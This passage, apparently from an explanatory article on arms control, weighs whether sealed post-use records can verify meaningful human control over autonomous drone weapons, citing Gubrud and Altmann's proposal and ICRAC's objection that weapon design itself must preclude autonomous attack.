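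The opposing view is that checking records after use does not remove a weapon's ability to attack without human control. An owner could keep a person in control for ten years of minor operations, with genuine records of each one, then switch every drone to autonomous attack on the first day of a major war. ICRAC, the committee that published Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, has itself told the Geneva talks that rules for operators are not enough, and that a weapon's design must make it incapable of operating without meaningful human control.

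Altmann's own reasons for wanting a ban support this objection. He fears that two forces with autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis within seconds, and a disclosure months later would not stop them. But he and Gubrud did not rely on records alone. They also expected powerful autonomous weapons to need large-scale testing that would be hard to hide. They thought their whole package of measures was sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at non-strategic targets, but accepted that states might need stronger ones for strategic threats.

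Proof that the AI did not release the bomb therefore does not establish the drone owner's original claim. But it provides evidence about the person at the console, which no inspection of the drone can provide. An owner with a separate release controller could add sealed records at little extra cost, and a Verifier should ask for both. Neither method works well for small munitions that explode out of radio contact, because inspectors cannot rule out an autonomous mode beforehand and the record ends before the AI takes over.
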